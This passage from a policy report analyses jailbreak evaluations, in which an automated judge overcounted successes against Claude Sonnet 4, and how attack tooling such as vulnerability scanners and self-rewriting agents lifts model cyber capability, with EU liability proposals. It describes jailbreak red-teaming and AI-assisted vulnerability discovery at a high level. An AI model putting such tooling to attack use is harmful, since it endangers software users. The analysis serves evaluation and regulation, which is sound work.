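|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the automated judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Actionable harm found by the manual check | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had counted 90 successes against Claude Sonnet 4, but all of them were false positives. The answers tended to follow the form of the request while declining to give the harmful content.

Suppose a buyer rejects every model with a jailbreak rate above 30%. Using the automated judge's figures, the buyer would reject both models and never learn that only one had produced anything dangerous. A 50% limit would happen to separate them correctly, but the figures give no reason to choose it. Riegler and colleagues worry that regulators could make the same mistake when they interpret the EU's AI Act, which requires certain systems to be "robust" without defining the word.

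The success rate also depends on how long the testers try. The judge counted 6.7% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes in the first two rounds and 46.7% in the later ones, as the attacking system improved. The same model could therefore pass or fail a 30% limit depending on when the test ended. A workable rule would have to specify the amount of effort and count harmful answers instead of apparent successes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks likewise measures what an attacker gains.

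The figure of 0% is less certain than it looks. One person checked the answers in a single pass and did not record the individual decisions. That person read only the answers the judge had flagged, and could have missed harmful ones among the rest. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide put the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 between 1.9% and 11.6%, though they still found a gap between the two models. Newer models had replaced both by mid-2026, so these results don't show how current models behave. The measurement problem could easily persist, because a judge that rewards the form of an answer can make the same error with any model.

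### A duty on whoever assembles the system

A developer tests a model with its own prompts, tooling and budget. Someone else with better tooling may get better results from the same model, so the developer's result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Riegler and colleagues conclude that the developer cannot be solely responsible for assessment. They would also make whoever assembles the system responsible, because that party controls the tooling and can best foresee what the model and tooling will do together.

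They find the same principle in existing EU law. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can take on the legal duties of its provider. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds free software into a product is responsible for the security of the finished product. But a company that builds tooling around a downloaded model may fall outside these rules, especially if it only uses the result internally. The European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building tooling uses no training compute.

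The proposed duty would apply to people who report or rely on capability measurements, such as evaluators, security testers and companies that build AI into their products. They would have to say how much of a result came from the model and how much from the rest of the system. The paper cites the June 2026 order as a decision that needed this information, since officials restricted two models after a test of one combination of model, prompt and task. Developers would still have to publish their results as lower bounds, describe the tooling they used, monitor the models they host, and test open-weight models thoroughly before release.

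None of this would stop attackers, who would ignore the duty, so Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions on models remain necessary. They also concede that their point about lower bounds is the best argument for restricting access, because caution is rational when a developer cannot know how much others will get out of a model. The duty would give officials and buyers better evidence to act on, but it is hard to enforce because anyone with the skill can write and share tooling.

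*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise proposes adding to controls on models, not replacing them. It recommends assessing what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time. This would be more useful than a single score, though developers would still have to guess what tooling attackers might build.

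### Whether good tooling takes an expert

The tooling took months of work and considerable knowledge of software flaws, and the small model achieved almost nothing without it. One objection to the experiment is that ordinary attackers lack this knowledge and would still need a strong model, so withholding strong models would still stop most attackers.

Riegler and colleagues agree that this barrier is real for the typical attacker. They reply that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build their own tooling, and that anyone can use published tooling.

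The experiment supports neither part of the reply and, by itself, fits the objection better. It involved no attackers, and the researchers did not try the tooling on a second program. Someone who downloaded the tooling would get a system tuned to nine known flaws in an artificial target. The researchers thought it would add little to attackers' abilities, which was one reason they planned to release it openly.

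Other evidence better supports the claim about skilled groups. GTG-1002, for example, built its own tooling, though it still depended on a frontier model that Anthropic could cut off. The reply also describes policy's aims too narrowly, because refusals and account checks are meant to hinder novices too. The case of the low-skilled firewall attacker shows why that matters.

The claim about published tooling is better supported. ARTEX spread widely after its developer withdrew it, and the scanner that Galea Curmi and Wilde used is open source. The security company AISLE has also publicly released a scanner. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the scanner repeatedly detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, even when it ran on models that activate as few as 3.6 billion parameters at a time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains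 that critics of AISLE's earlier tests had objected that the small models received detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. The new scanner is designed to search a whole codebase without such hints. However, detecting a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and the smallest models in the crash tests failed every hard task even when given a description of the flaw.

Designing tooling may also come to require less expertise. AgentFlow rewrites its own tooling based on why an attempt failed. Using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, it found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, two of them critical. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which a state or a rich criminal group could afford but most attackers could not. But if someone published the resulting design, other attackers could use it without repeating the search.
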